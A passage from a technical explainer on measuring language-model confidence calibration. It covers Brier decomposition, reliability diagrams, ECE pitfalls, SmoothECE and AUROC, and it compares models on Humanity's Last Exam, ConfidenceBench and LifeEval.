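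| 0.50 for every answer | 0.500 | 0.2500 | 0.693 |
| 1 for every answer | 0.320 | 0.3200 | Infinite |

The recalibrated numbers, which are the actual shares of correct answers in each group, do best on both proper scores. Total certainty does best on absolute error, even though 64 of the 200 answers are wrong. The stated numbers get almost the same log score as saying 50% every time, because the model's confident errors cancel nearly everything it gained on the other answers.

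This matters even when no one is gaming the score. An engineer who tries twenty prompts and keeps the one with the lowest absolute error will tend to end up with the one that produces the most extreme numbers.

A rule can be proper without being strictly proper. One example is counting how often confidence falls on the correct side of 50%. Under this rule, no report has a better expected score than the true probability, but 0.55 and 0.95 always score the same, so the rule can't detect overconfidence.

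### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

In the table, giving every answer a confidence of 0.68 earns a better Brier score than using the model's own confidences. Any constant from 0.60 to 0.76 would also do better, so a rough estimate of the model's accuracy would have been enough. To find out why the model's confidences score worse, the engineer can split the Brier score into the three parts introduced in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (Murphy, 1973).

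Put answers with the same stated confidence into one group. Group k contains a share wₖ of all the answers, has stated confidence pₖ and is right with frequency qₖ. The overall accuracy is ȳ. The algebra from the proof above applies inside each group, which gives:

B = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² + Σ wₖqₖ(1 − qₖ)

The second sum is the variance of the outcomes within groups. It equals their total variance, ȳ(1 − ȳ), minus the variance between groups, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows line by line. The result is:

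B = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The first term is reliability. Despite its name it measures error, so lower is better, and it is zero when every group's confidence matches its accuracy. The middle term is resolution, which measures how far the groups differ in accuracy, so higher is better. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the share of answers that are right. For the 200 answers, the terms are:

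Reliability = 0.5 × 0.15² + 0.3 × 0.20² + 0.2 × 0² = 0.0233

Resolution = 0.5 × 0.12² + 0.3 × 0.08² + 0.2 × 0.18² = 0.0156

Uncertainty = 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.2176

B = 0.0233 − 0.0156 + 0.2176 = 0.2253

A constant confidence of 0.68 has no reliability error and no resolution, so its score equals the uncertainty term. The model's confidences contain information, but their reliability error is larger than their resolution, so they score worse than the constant. The 40 answers at 0.50 are a fifth of the set but supply about two fifths of the resolution, because it is useful to know which answers are as likely to be wrong as right. The 60 answers at 0.80 contribute slightly more reliability error than the 100 at 0.95.

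*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert) shows that the same terms can be found by subtracting one overall score from another. Reliability is the stated score minus the recalibrated score (0.2253 − 0.2020), and resolution is the constant's score minus the recalibrated score (0.2176 − 0.2020). The same subtractions work for the log score, giving a reliability of 0.101 and a resolution of 0.036. Bröcker (2008) proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that every proper score has a decomposition of this kind.

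Two hundred answers are too few to show whether the stated numbers are worse than a constant. Their scores differ by 0.0077, with a standard error of about 0.013, so another 200 answers could easily reverse the order. The score of 0.2020 is also slightly optimistic because the same answers were used to work out the corrections and to score them.

Confidence scores often take many values, so the engineer has to group similar ones into bins. If the bins are wide, the three terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) used ten bins of equal width. The terms came within 0.001 of the Brier score for a probe, but were off by 0.003 to 0.006 for stated confidence, which varied more inside each bin. Very narrow bins are worse, because if each answer has its own bin, the "recalibrated" confidence is 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong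 one, and even random numbers appear to have perfect resolution.

Alves and Vermeersch (2026) found in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* that the decomposition can completely change a ranking. They compared eight sources of confidence for 10,705 answers from a 2-billion-parameter model. Nearly all the answers were to reading-comprehension questions, and about 81% were right. The last column of the table gives the Brier score after they fitted a smooth increasing curve from raw to corrected confidence, which corrects the scale without changing the ranking of answers.

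| Source | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the final layer | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Answer token probability | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Separate call asking the model to judge its answer | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Constant at the overall accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

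Before rescaling, the probe looked no better than the constant, and the stated confidence looked slightly better than the probe. The probe's numbers were much too low, partly because of how Alves and Vermeersch had weighted its training data, but they separated right answers from wrong ones well. The stated confidence stayed close to the overall accuracy, so it was little use for judging any particular answer. An engineer who chose by the raw Brier score would have discarded the probe, which was the best source. A poor score is easy to fix with graded answers if it comes mainly from poor reliability, but low resolution requires a different source.

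### Comparing models of different accuracy

A lower Brier score doesn't necessarily mean better calibration, because the score includes an uncertainty term that depends on the model's accuracy. This term is 0.25 for a model that is right half the time, 0.09 at 90% accuracy and 0.0475 at 95%. A model that is 95% accurate and always states 100% confidence is overconfident, but its Brier score of 0.05 is lower than the 0.2176 of a perfectly calibrated model that is 68% accurate and always states 68%.

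Gneiting and Raftery advise comparing forecasters only on exactly the same situations. Unlike two weather forecasters predicting rain in the same city, two language models answering the same questions don't meet this condition, because each forecasts whether its own answers are right. If one model answers more questions correctly, the two models have different events to forecast.

A common remedy is the Brier skill score, which *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) uses for confidence in generated code:

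Skill = 1 − B / (ȳ(1 − ȳ))

The skill score is 0 for a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy, 1 for a perfect forecast, and negative for any forecast worse than the constant one. For the 200 answers, the score is −0.04 using the model's stated confidence and 0.07 after recalibration.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and treated a lower Brier score as better calibration. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied at 0.103, but Claude was right 76.0% of the time and Gemini 82.7%. Constants at those accuracies would score 0.182 and 0.143, so Claude's skill score is 0.44 and Gemini's is 0.28. A human volunteer with a Brier score of 0.105 and an accuracy of 70.5% did better than both, with a skill score of 0.50.

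The choice of baseline also matters. *Confidence Bench* uses 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence each time. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.191, slightly worse than that baseline. But it was right 67.3% of the time, and it would have scored 0.220 if it had stated 67.3% confidence for every answer, so its confidence numbers carried useful information.

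When accuracy is very low, the Brier score can make a model's stated confidence look better than it is. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to state its confidence and tested it on several sets of questions. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.173 on the trivia set TriviaQA and 0.163 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. But its accuracy was 63% on TriviaQA and only 5% on SimpleQA, where always stating 5% would have scored 0.048. Relative to always stating the model's accuracy on each set, its skill score was 0.26 on TriviaQA and −2.4 on SimpleQA.

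The skill score corrects only for overall accuracy. Hoessly simulated two sets of events that each happened half the time on average. In one set the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and in the other they clustered around one half. Forecasts with random errors of up to 0.2 had a typical Brier score of 0.179 on the first set, while perfect forecasts scored 0.200 on the second. A constant forecast of one half scored 0.25 on both sets, so the flawed forecasts also had the higher skill score. A model can therefore score better only because its questions divide clearly into easy and impossible ones.

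Another weakness of the skill score as a target is that it is generally improper, as Gneiting and Raftery note, even though the Brier score is proper. A forecaster can therefore gain by exaggerating, although Murphy showed that this benefit disappears as the number of independent forecasts grows. An engineer comparing confidence methods on one fixed set of answers doesn't need the skill score, because the uncertainty term is the same for every method and the plain Brier score gives the same ranking.

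## Drawing and reading a reliability diagram

The reliability term of the Brier score shows how far confidence is from accuracy overall, but not where on the scale the errors lie. A reliability diagram does. It grew out of tables that meteorologists used to check rain forecasts, which Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, trace back to 1920. To draw one for a language model:

1. Sort the graded answers by confidence.
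2. Divide them into bins, such as 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on.
3. In each bin, work out the mean confidence and the share of answers that are right.
4. Plot the share right (vertical axis) against the mean confidence (horizontal axis), and draw the diagonal where the two are equal.
5. Add an error bar to each point, and show how many answers are in each bin.

The model is overconfident in ranges where the point falls below the diagonal and underconfident where it falls above. Each point's horizontal position should be its bin's mean confidence, not the bin's midpoint. If a bin runs from 0.8 to 0.9 and every answer in it has a confidence of 0.80, plotting the point at 0.85 puts it 0.05 too far to the right.

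Without counts, a point based on four answers looks as well supported as one based on 400. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) puts a histogram of the confidence values under the diagram, and *Calibrate* (2022) suggests varying the size of the markers with the count.

Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) used the standard formula for the error bars in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* If a share q of the n answers in a bin is right, the standard error is √(q(1 − q)/n), and the bar extends 1.96 standard errors each way. About 95% of such bars contain the true accuracy when the bins are large. The formula fails in small bins where the model is nearly always right. With 10 right answers out of 10, it gives a bar of zero length, although a model that is right 75% of the time would get all 10 right about once in 18 attempts. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 0.72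 to 1 for the same bin. Han and colleagues omitted bins with fewer than 30 answers from one of their diagrams.

The 200 answers from the previous section have only three confidence values, so each value can be its own bin:

| Mean confidence | Answers | Share right | Gap | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 0.80 | −0.15 | 0.04 | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.06 | 0.48 to 0.72 |
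| 0.50 | 40 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.35 to 0.65 |

The left-hand point lies on the diagonal, and the other two lie well below it. Their gaps are 3.7 and 3.2 standard errors, too large to be chance. The point at 0.50 is only weak evidence of good calibration, because with 40 answers the true accuracy could still be 0.40 or 0.60. In a diagram with ten bins, it's normal for a bar or two to miss the diagonal, since even a perfectly calibrated model has about a 40% chance that at least one of its ten 95% bars will miss.

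The three points rise from left to right, so higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. If they formed a flat line, confidence would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ wₖ|qₖ − pₖ|

Here wₖ is the share of all answers in bin k, qₖ is the share of them that are right and pₖ is their mean confidence. For the 200 answers:

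ECE = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.135

The ECE equals the difference between the model's mean confidence (0.815) and its accuracy (0.68) because no bin is underconfident. If some bins were, the ECE would be larger than this difference.

Some leaderboards use a root-mean-square (RMS) version, which squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root:

RMS calibration error = √(Σ wₖ(qₖ − pₖ)²)

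The RMS error for the 200 answers is 0.152, the square root of the Brier score's reliability term. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard for 2,500 very difficult questions, reports RMS error in percentage points. The RMS error is never smaller than the ECE, and it gives more weight to large gaps. Suppose one model is off by 0.10 in every bin, while another is off by 0.50 on a fifth of its answers and perfectly calibrated on the rest. Both have an ECE of 0.10, but their RMS errors are 0.10 and 0.22. An RMS error from one paper therefore can't be compared with an ECE from another, though both are often called "calibration error".

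### What a low error can hide

Giving all 200 answers a confidence of 0.68, the overall accuracy, puts a single point on the diagonal, so the ECE is zero. *JUCAL* (2026) shows that someone could easily exploit this by replacing a classifier's top probability on every input with its overall accuracy, which gives a perfect ECE but discards all the information about individual cases.

Something similar happens unintentionally in practice. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* compares recalibrated stated confidence with a probe on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. With ten bins, the ECE was 0.033 for stated confidence and 0.034 for the probe, but the probe had a higher resolution, 0.052 compared with 0.032. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the overall accuracy, never going above 0.50 in nine of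 the ten test settings.

Pooling different kinds of question can also hide errors. In the earlier example, where 80% confidence was too low for geography and too high for pharmacology, the ECE is 0.15 on each subject but zero on an even mix of the two. Han and colleagues found similar opposite errors in OpenAI's o3, whose mean confidence was about 35 points above its accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam and about 13 points below its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of simple maths problems. In a pooled test, these errors would partly cancel wherever the two sets shared a bin. Drawing a separate diagram for each kind of question that matters to the user avoids this problem.

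Errors can cancel inside a bin even when the questions are all alike. Suppose a bin contains 50 answers at 0.82 confidence that are right 88% of the time and 50 answers at 0.88 that are right 82% of the time. The bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so its gap is zero, although the model's confidence is off by 0.06 in both groups and is higher for the less accurate group.

### Sampling noise

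ECE can also be too high. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is right 80% of the time, and an engineer tests it with 20 answers in each of ten bins. Each bin's accuracy has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/20) = 0.09. Half the bins will tend to fall above the diagonal and half below, but ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so the errors don't cancel. The average size of a random error is about 0.8 times its standard error, so this model will have an ECE of about 0.07.

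With n answers spread evenly over b bins, and an accuracy of q in each, the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model is roughly:

0.8 × √(q(1 − q) × b/n)

| Answers, in ten equal bins | ECE of a perfectly calibrated model at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.07 |
| 500 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 2,500 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

A perfectly calibrated model could therefore have an ECE of 0.03 on a thousand answers, and distinguishing a method with an ECE of 0.02 from one with 0.03 requires several thousand. Noise could likewise account for most of either ECE on the 842 questions above.

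Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 predictions in 15 equal-width bins, and found that the measured ECE was systematically large. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. This makes sense because noise can only widen the measured gap in a bin whose true gap is zero, whereas it is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it when the true gap is 0.15.

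The problem is milder for a badly calibrated language model. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) repeatedly draws random subsets from the 771 items of WinoBias, a test for gender bias, and measures the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on each. The average ECE fell only from 0.263 with 50 items to 0.240 with 500. The spread between subsets mattered more, with a standard deviation of 0.038 at 50 items and 0.008 at 500. The second figure understates the spread to expect with newly collected questions, because subsets of 500 drawn from a pool of 771 share most of their items.

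One way to correct the bias is to subtract the expected noise, q(1 − q)/(n − 1), from each bin's squared gap before averaging. For the 200 answers, this lowers the RMS error from 0.152 to 0.141.

### Bootstrap intervals

Engineers usually use the bootstrap to put an interval around a calibration score. They draw 200 answers at random from the original 200, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They recompute the score on this new set, repeat the process at least a thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. If a model answered each question several times, they should draw questions and keep all the answers to each one, because repeated answers to one question aren't independent evidence.

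The bootstrap interval for the ECE of the 200 answers is about 0.09 to 0.21. Its centre is near 0.15, higher than the measured 0.135, because each redrawn set adds noise to the noise already in the data. ECE can't be negative, so the interval will almost always exclude zero, even for a perfectly calibrated model.

A better check for miscalibration is to keep the model's confidence values and simulate the grades. The engineer marks each answer right with probability equal to its confidence, computes the ECE, and repeats the process. For these 200 answers, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.03 and rarely exceed 0.07, so an ECE of 0.135 is clear evidence of miscalibration.

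### Choosing the bins

Wide bins hide errors that cancel out, while narrow bins contain too few answers to measure accuracy well. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the number of answers but also depends on the model's confidence values and its true errors, which the engineer doesn't know in advance.

Equal-width bins work poorly for language models because most of their confidence values are high, which leaves the lower bins nearly empty. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins, which each hold the same number of answers, give a less biased ECE. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses equal-count bins and sets their number with Sturges' rule, log₂ n + 1 rounded up, which gives 11 bins for 1,000 answers and 9 for 200. The rule avoids an arbitrary choice of bin count, but it doesn't remove the noise, and nine bins of about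 22 answers have nearly the same bias as ten bins of 20.

Roelofs and colleagues proposed a "sweep" method that uses the data to set the number of bins. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. Assuming that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy, a fall suggests that the bins have become too small. They tested whether each measure would lead an engineer to the best of three recalibration methods for ten image classifiers. The sweep led to the best method for seven classifiers, and the standard ECE for three. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) applies the sweep to language models.

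Stated confidence causes a further problem because it piles up on round numbers. Dai and Wang found that six models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values on a 0-to-100 scale, and that a single value made up between 36% and 68% of each model's replies. Many round numbers, such as 80 and 90, fall exactly on the border between two bins, so a small change in the bins can move a large block of answers. For LLaMA-4-Maverick's answers on the general-knowledge test MMLU, Dai and Wang obtained three quite different results from the same confidence values:

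| Bins | ECE |
|---|---|
| 10 equal-count | 0.078 |
| 10 equal-width | 0.115 |
| 20 equal-width | 0.145 |

Equal-count bins don't fully solve this either. If 68% of a model's replies are "100", at least six of ten equal-count bins contain only that value, and which answers go into which bin depends on their order in the file. For stated confidence, it is usually better to give each common value its own bin, as in the table of 200 answers, and to merge rare values with their neighbours.

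### Smoothing instead of binning

Binning also means that a tiny change in confidence can change ECE a lot. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to every answer and is right half the time, so its ECE is zero. If its confidence changes to 0.501 on the right answers and 0.499 on the wrong ones, and a bin border at 0.5 separates the two groups, the ECE rises to about 0.5.

Błasiok and Nakkiran replace the bins with a moving weighted average. To estimate accuracy at a confidence of 0.7, their method uses all the answers, but gives the most weight to those with confidence near 0.7. The weights follow a bell curve K, reflected at 0 and 1 so that none of it falls outside the scale:

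Estimated accuracy at t = Σ K(t, pᵢ)yᵢ / Σ K(t, pᵢ)

Plotting this for every t gives a smooth curve instead of separate points. The matching score, SmoothECE, averages the errors yᵢ − pᵢ in the same way and adds up the absolute result over the whole scale:

SmoothECE = ∫ |(1/n) Σ K(t, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ)| dt

The width of the bell curve matters as much as the number of bins did, but the method sets it automatically in proportion to the calibration error, so a worse-calibrated model gets a broader average. In one of Błasiok and Nakkiran's examples, ECE with 15 bins was 0.161 and SmoothECE was 0.138, with a margin of 0.016. For the 200 answers, SmoothECE is 0.135, the same as the ECE, because no group is underconfident and averaging neighbouring errors therefore does not cancel any of them out.

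*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses smoothed diagrams for language models. It adds a grey histogram of confidence values and a black cross that marks the model's mean confidence and accuracy, so a reader can see the overall bias.

SmoothECE solves only the problem of choosing bins. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) points out that it keeps ECE's other main drawbacks, and a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy still gets an excellent score. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists a different measure, also called smooth ECE, which smooths the outcomes instead of the errors and fixes the smoothing width at 0.01.

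### AUROC, the companion measure

Calibration error doesn't show whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so a report also needs a measure of discrimination, usually AUROC. To calculate it, the engineer pairs every right answer with every wrong one. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) scores a pair 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence and one half if the two are tied.

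The 200 answers include 136 right and 64 wrong ones, which makes 8,704 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 4,240 pairs, and the two are tied in 2,864:

AUROC = (4,240 + 0.5 × 2,864) / 8,704 = 0.65

The standard error is about 0.04, so the confidence does only slightly better than chance. A third of the pairs are ties because the confidence takes only three values. A constant confidence ties every pair and scores exactly 0.5.

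AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so recalibrating 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50 to 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50 leaves it at 0.65, even though the ECE on these answers falls to zero. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider AUROC the less useful measure for deployment because it doesn't test whether confidence matches accuracy. That is right for a reader who takes a stated 80% at face value, but discrimination matters more to an engineer who can recalibrate.

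Training can also lower a model's ECE without improving its AUROC. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports this result for Qwen3-8B, trained with a reward that penalised miscalibration. It happened because the model had only shifted its stated confidence among a few common values.

Pooling can also distort AUROC, usually by inflating it. On Humanity's Last Exam, Han and colleagues saw no strong relation between o3's confidence and its accuracy. But o3 was both more confident and more accurate on GSM8K, so pooling the two datasets would raise the AUROC by pairing right answers from GSM8K with wrong ones from the exam, without making o3's confidence any more useful within the exam.

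### What a credible report contains

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, although OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had included some. They propose reporting a calibration score with every benchmark result, which would take little extra work because most benchmarks already grade each answer.

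A single score would not reveal most of the problems above. ffrench-Constant and colleagues come closer to a full report by giving the Brier score, the signed gap between confidence and accuracy for each type of question, ECE with a stated number of bins, smoothed diagrams and the variation over three runs. They also state that they replace each refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence.

A reader should expect to find:

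- the source of the confidence, the exact prompt, and the rules for grading answers and handling refusals
- the number of questions, the accuracy and the mean confidence
- a reliability diagram with counts and error bars, repeated for each important type of question
- the calibration error, with its exact formula and binning or smoothing method, next to the value that a perfectly calibrated model would get from noise alone
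- the Brier score, next to that of a constant equal to the model's accuracy
- AUROC, computed within each type of question as well as overall
- bootstrap intervals for the scores, and for the difference between any two methods that the report ranks

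## How well current models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

Current models are usually overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, so the same model can look well or badly calibrated depending on the test. Three tests in which models give a numerical confidence with each answer show this, though each has weaknesses that affect how to interpret its results.

### Humanity's Last Exam

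Scale Labs asks each model to state a confidence between 0% and 100% with every answer on Humanity's Last Exam, and uses another language model, o3-mini, to grade the answers. When the test came out in early 2025, every model got fewer than 10% of the questions right, with RMS calibration errors above 80 points. On the leaderboard after its September 2026 update, the top model gets 54.8% right with an error of 39 points, and the runner-up gets 46.5% right with an error of 20 points.

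Much of this improvement would have happened even if the models had always stated 100% confidence. The calibration error of a model that does this equals its share of wrong answers, so the error falls as the model gets better at the questions. The last column of the table gives each model's share of wrong answers. The results for o1 and o3 come from Han and colleagues, and those for the other named models come from Scale Labs' figures for May 2026.

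| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always stated 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 20.3% | 34 | 80 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| Runner-up, September 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
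| Top model, September 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |

The top model's calibration error is less than half of o1's, but both models' errors are close to what they would have been if the models had always been certain. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error is even closer to that level. Only o3 and the runner-up have less than half the error they would have had if they had always been certain.

A low calibration error may not show that a model's confidence is informative. Han and colleagues replaced each model's confidence with random numbers from 0 to 100 and recalculated the error. For o3, the error was 36 with random numbers, not significantly worse than the 34 with the model's own. For o1, random numbers lowered the error from 83 to 45. For a model that is right half the time, evenly spread random numbers give an RMS error of about 29 points (√(1/12) = 0.29). The top model on the leaderboard has a larger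 error than that. The runner-up has a smaller one, but it could have reached zero by stating 46.5%, its accuracy, every time. The leaderboard doesn't measure discrimination, so it can't show whether the runner-up's confidence is more informative than that.

The organisers' choice of questions also makes models look overconfident. They accepted a question for review only if several leading models failed it, and about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions met this condition. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 90% confidence to its answers on 1,000 submitted questions gets 100 wrong. If only those 100 pass the filter, the model will have 90% confidence and 0% accuracy on the finished test. This effect is strongest for the models used as filters, and it applies to later models only as far as they make the same mistakes.

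Wrong answer keys have a similar effect. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the benchmark's team partly replicated the finding. If 30% of the keys are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer scores about 70%, so its justified near-certainty looks 30 points too high. Wrong keys can't explain much of o1's calibration error of 83, because correcting them would add only a few points to its 8% accuracy. They could explain more of the error for models that now get half the questions right.

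### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues avoided the filtering problem by writing their 200 questions by hand and keeping them private. There are 50 in each of four categories:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
- calculations in which one rounding slip leads to a plausible wrong option
- word lookup, such as the fifth word of a chapter of a Harry Potter novel
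- "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day

Over three runs, the 15 models' Brier scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367, and five models did worse than the guessing baseline of 0.1875. Ranking models by Brier score mixes accuracy with calibration, as the earlier comparison of Claude and Gemini showed, so the table also gives the skill score.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Skill score |
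|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.28 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 | −0.48 |

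ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that larger models are better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation. That holds for Google's 3.1 models, where nearly all of Flash-Lite's numbers were either close to 25% or above 80%, with little relation to whether it was right. It doesn't clearly hold for GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. Their skill scores are almost equal, so GPT-5's better Brier score reflects its higher accuracy. Nano also failed to give a usable answer 18.7% of the time, which makes the comparison less certain.

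A test of 200 questions is too small to rank the leading models. At this size, the standard error of a Brier score near 0.1 is between 0.01 and 0.02, about as large as the gap between first place and GPT-5. The published margins of error are smaller because they cover only the variation between runs on the same questions. Noise alone can also give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of 0.07 when its 200 answers are split into ten bins, and the lowest ECEs in the table are close to that.

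On the "unknowable" questions, models typically stated 25% confidence but were right far more often, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe as underconfidence. If nobody could know the answers, the models must have been using clues in the options, perhaps because hand-written wrong answers tend to look wrong. Stating 25% is sensible when a question looks unanswerable, so the gap is mostly due to a flaw in the questions.

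The human result comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and exactly a minute per question. The volunteer got 88% right in mathematics, 92% in spatial reasoning, 56% in word lookup and 28% on the unknowable questions. These average 66%, which doesn't match the reported overall accuracy of 70.5%. The volunteer matched the best models under these conditions, but one person's score can't represent people in general.

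### LifeEval and the hard-easy effect

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues looked for it in 11 models from 2024 and 2025, using six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, and their average accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test and when judging whether someone else's answer was fabricated. On science questions and reading comprehension, all but the smallest were underconfident.

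Logic puzzles differ from science questions in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test that changes little else. In LifeEval, a model learns a person's sex and the age they have already reached, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability for any guess:

P(within r years of guess k) = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for every age i from k − r to k + r

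Sᵢ is the chance that the person survives to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that a person who reaches age i dies at that age. The comparison therefore needs no graded outcomes, and the accuracy figures have no sampling noise.

When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 percentage points between the two conditions and stated confidence rose by 46, so the models adjusted their confidence for difficulty only a little more than half as much as they should have.

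Part of the hard-easy effect can be a statistical artefact. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions in a test and a 50% chance on the other half, but can't tell which are which. Its best policy is to state 70% every time, which makes it perfectly calibrated. If a researcher then sorts the questions by difficulty, the model will look 20 points underconfident on the easy half and 20 points overconfident on the hard half. Comparisons between whole question sets can have the same problem, because a model may have no way of knowing that a set is unusually hard for it. Michael and colleagues also made their comparison between question sets after seeing the results. By then the logic set had shrunk from 230 questions to 86, because they kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form.

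The objection is much weaker for LifeEval, where the question states the margin. Guessing a lifespan to within a year is clearly harder than guessing it to within 20 years. Michael and colleagues favour the explanation that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and therefore regresses towards the middle. But noise that raises some numbers and lowers others by the same amount would mostly cancel in an average over hundreds of answers, and it would not leave a gap of 25 points. Some models also avoided the effect almost entirely on the same questions, so the test does not make it inevitable.

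| LifeEval average | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of the guesses | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Hard-easy slope | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The slope measures how much overconfidence grows as the best achievable probability falls. It is 0 if confidence follows difficulty exactly and about 1 if confidence ignores it. Claude Haiku 3, an older small model, had an average confidence of 80% and a slope of 0.996, so the margin had almost no effect on its stated confidence. DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.05.

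### Whether more reasoning helps

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better calibrated on LifeEval, but the chat models in the comparison included older and smaller ones. The fairest comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3, since DeepSeek built both on the same base model. R1 had an ECE of 0.031, compared with 0.124 for V3. Michael and colleagues asked both models to reason step by step, so the difference probably comes from R1's training and the length of its reasoning.

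ConfidenceBench offers a cleaner comparison because ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. GPT-5's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high, so high effort brought no improvement over standard. Accuracy rose slightly from low to standard, which accounts for less than half of the gain in Brier score. However, the whole gain is only 1.5 times the typical variation between runs at low effort.

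Other results point the opposite way. On Humanity's Last Exam, two of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, stated average confidences of 93% and 96% but answered 8% and 13% of the questions correctly. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite, found that training models to reason can make them worse at declining unanswerable questions.

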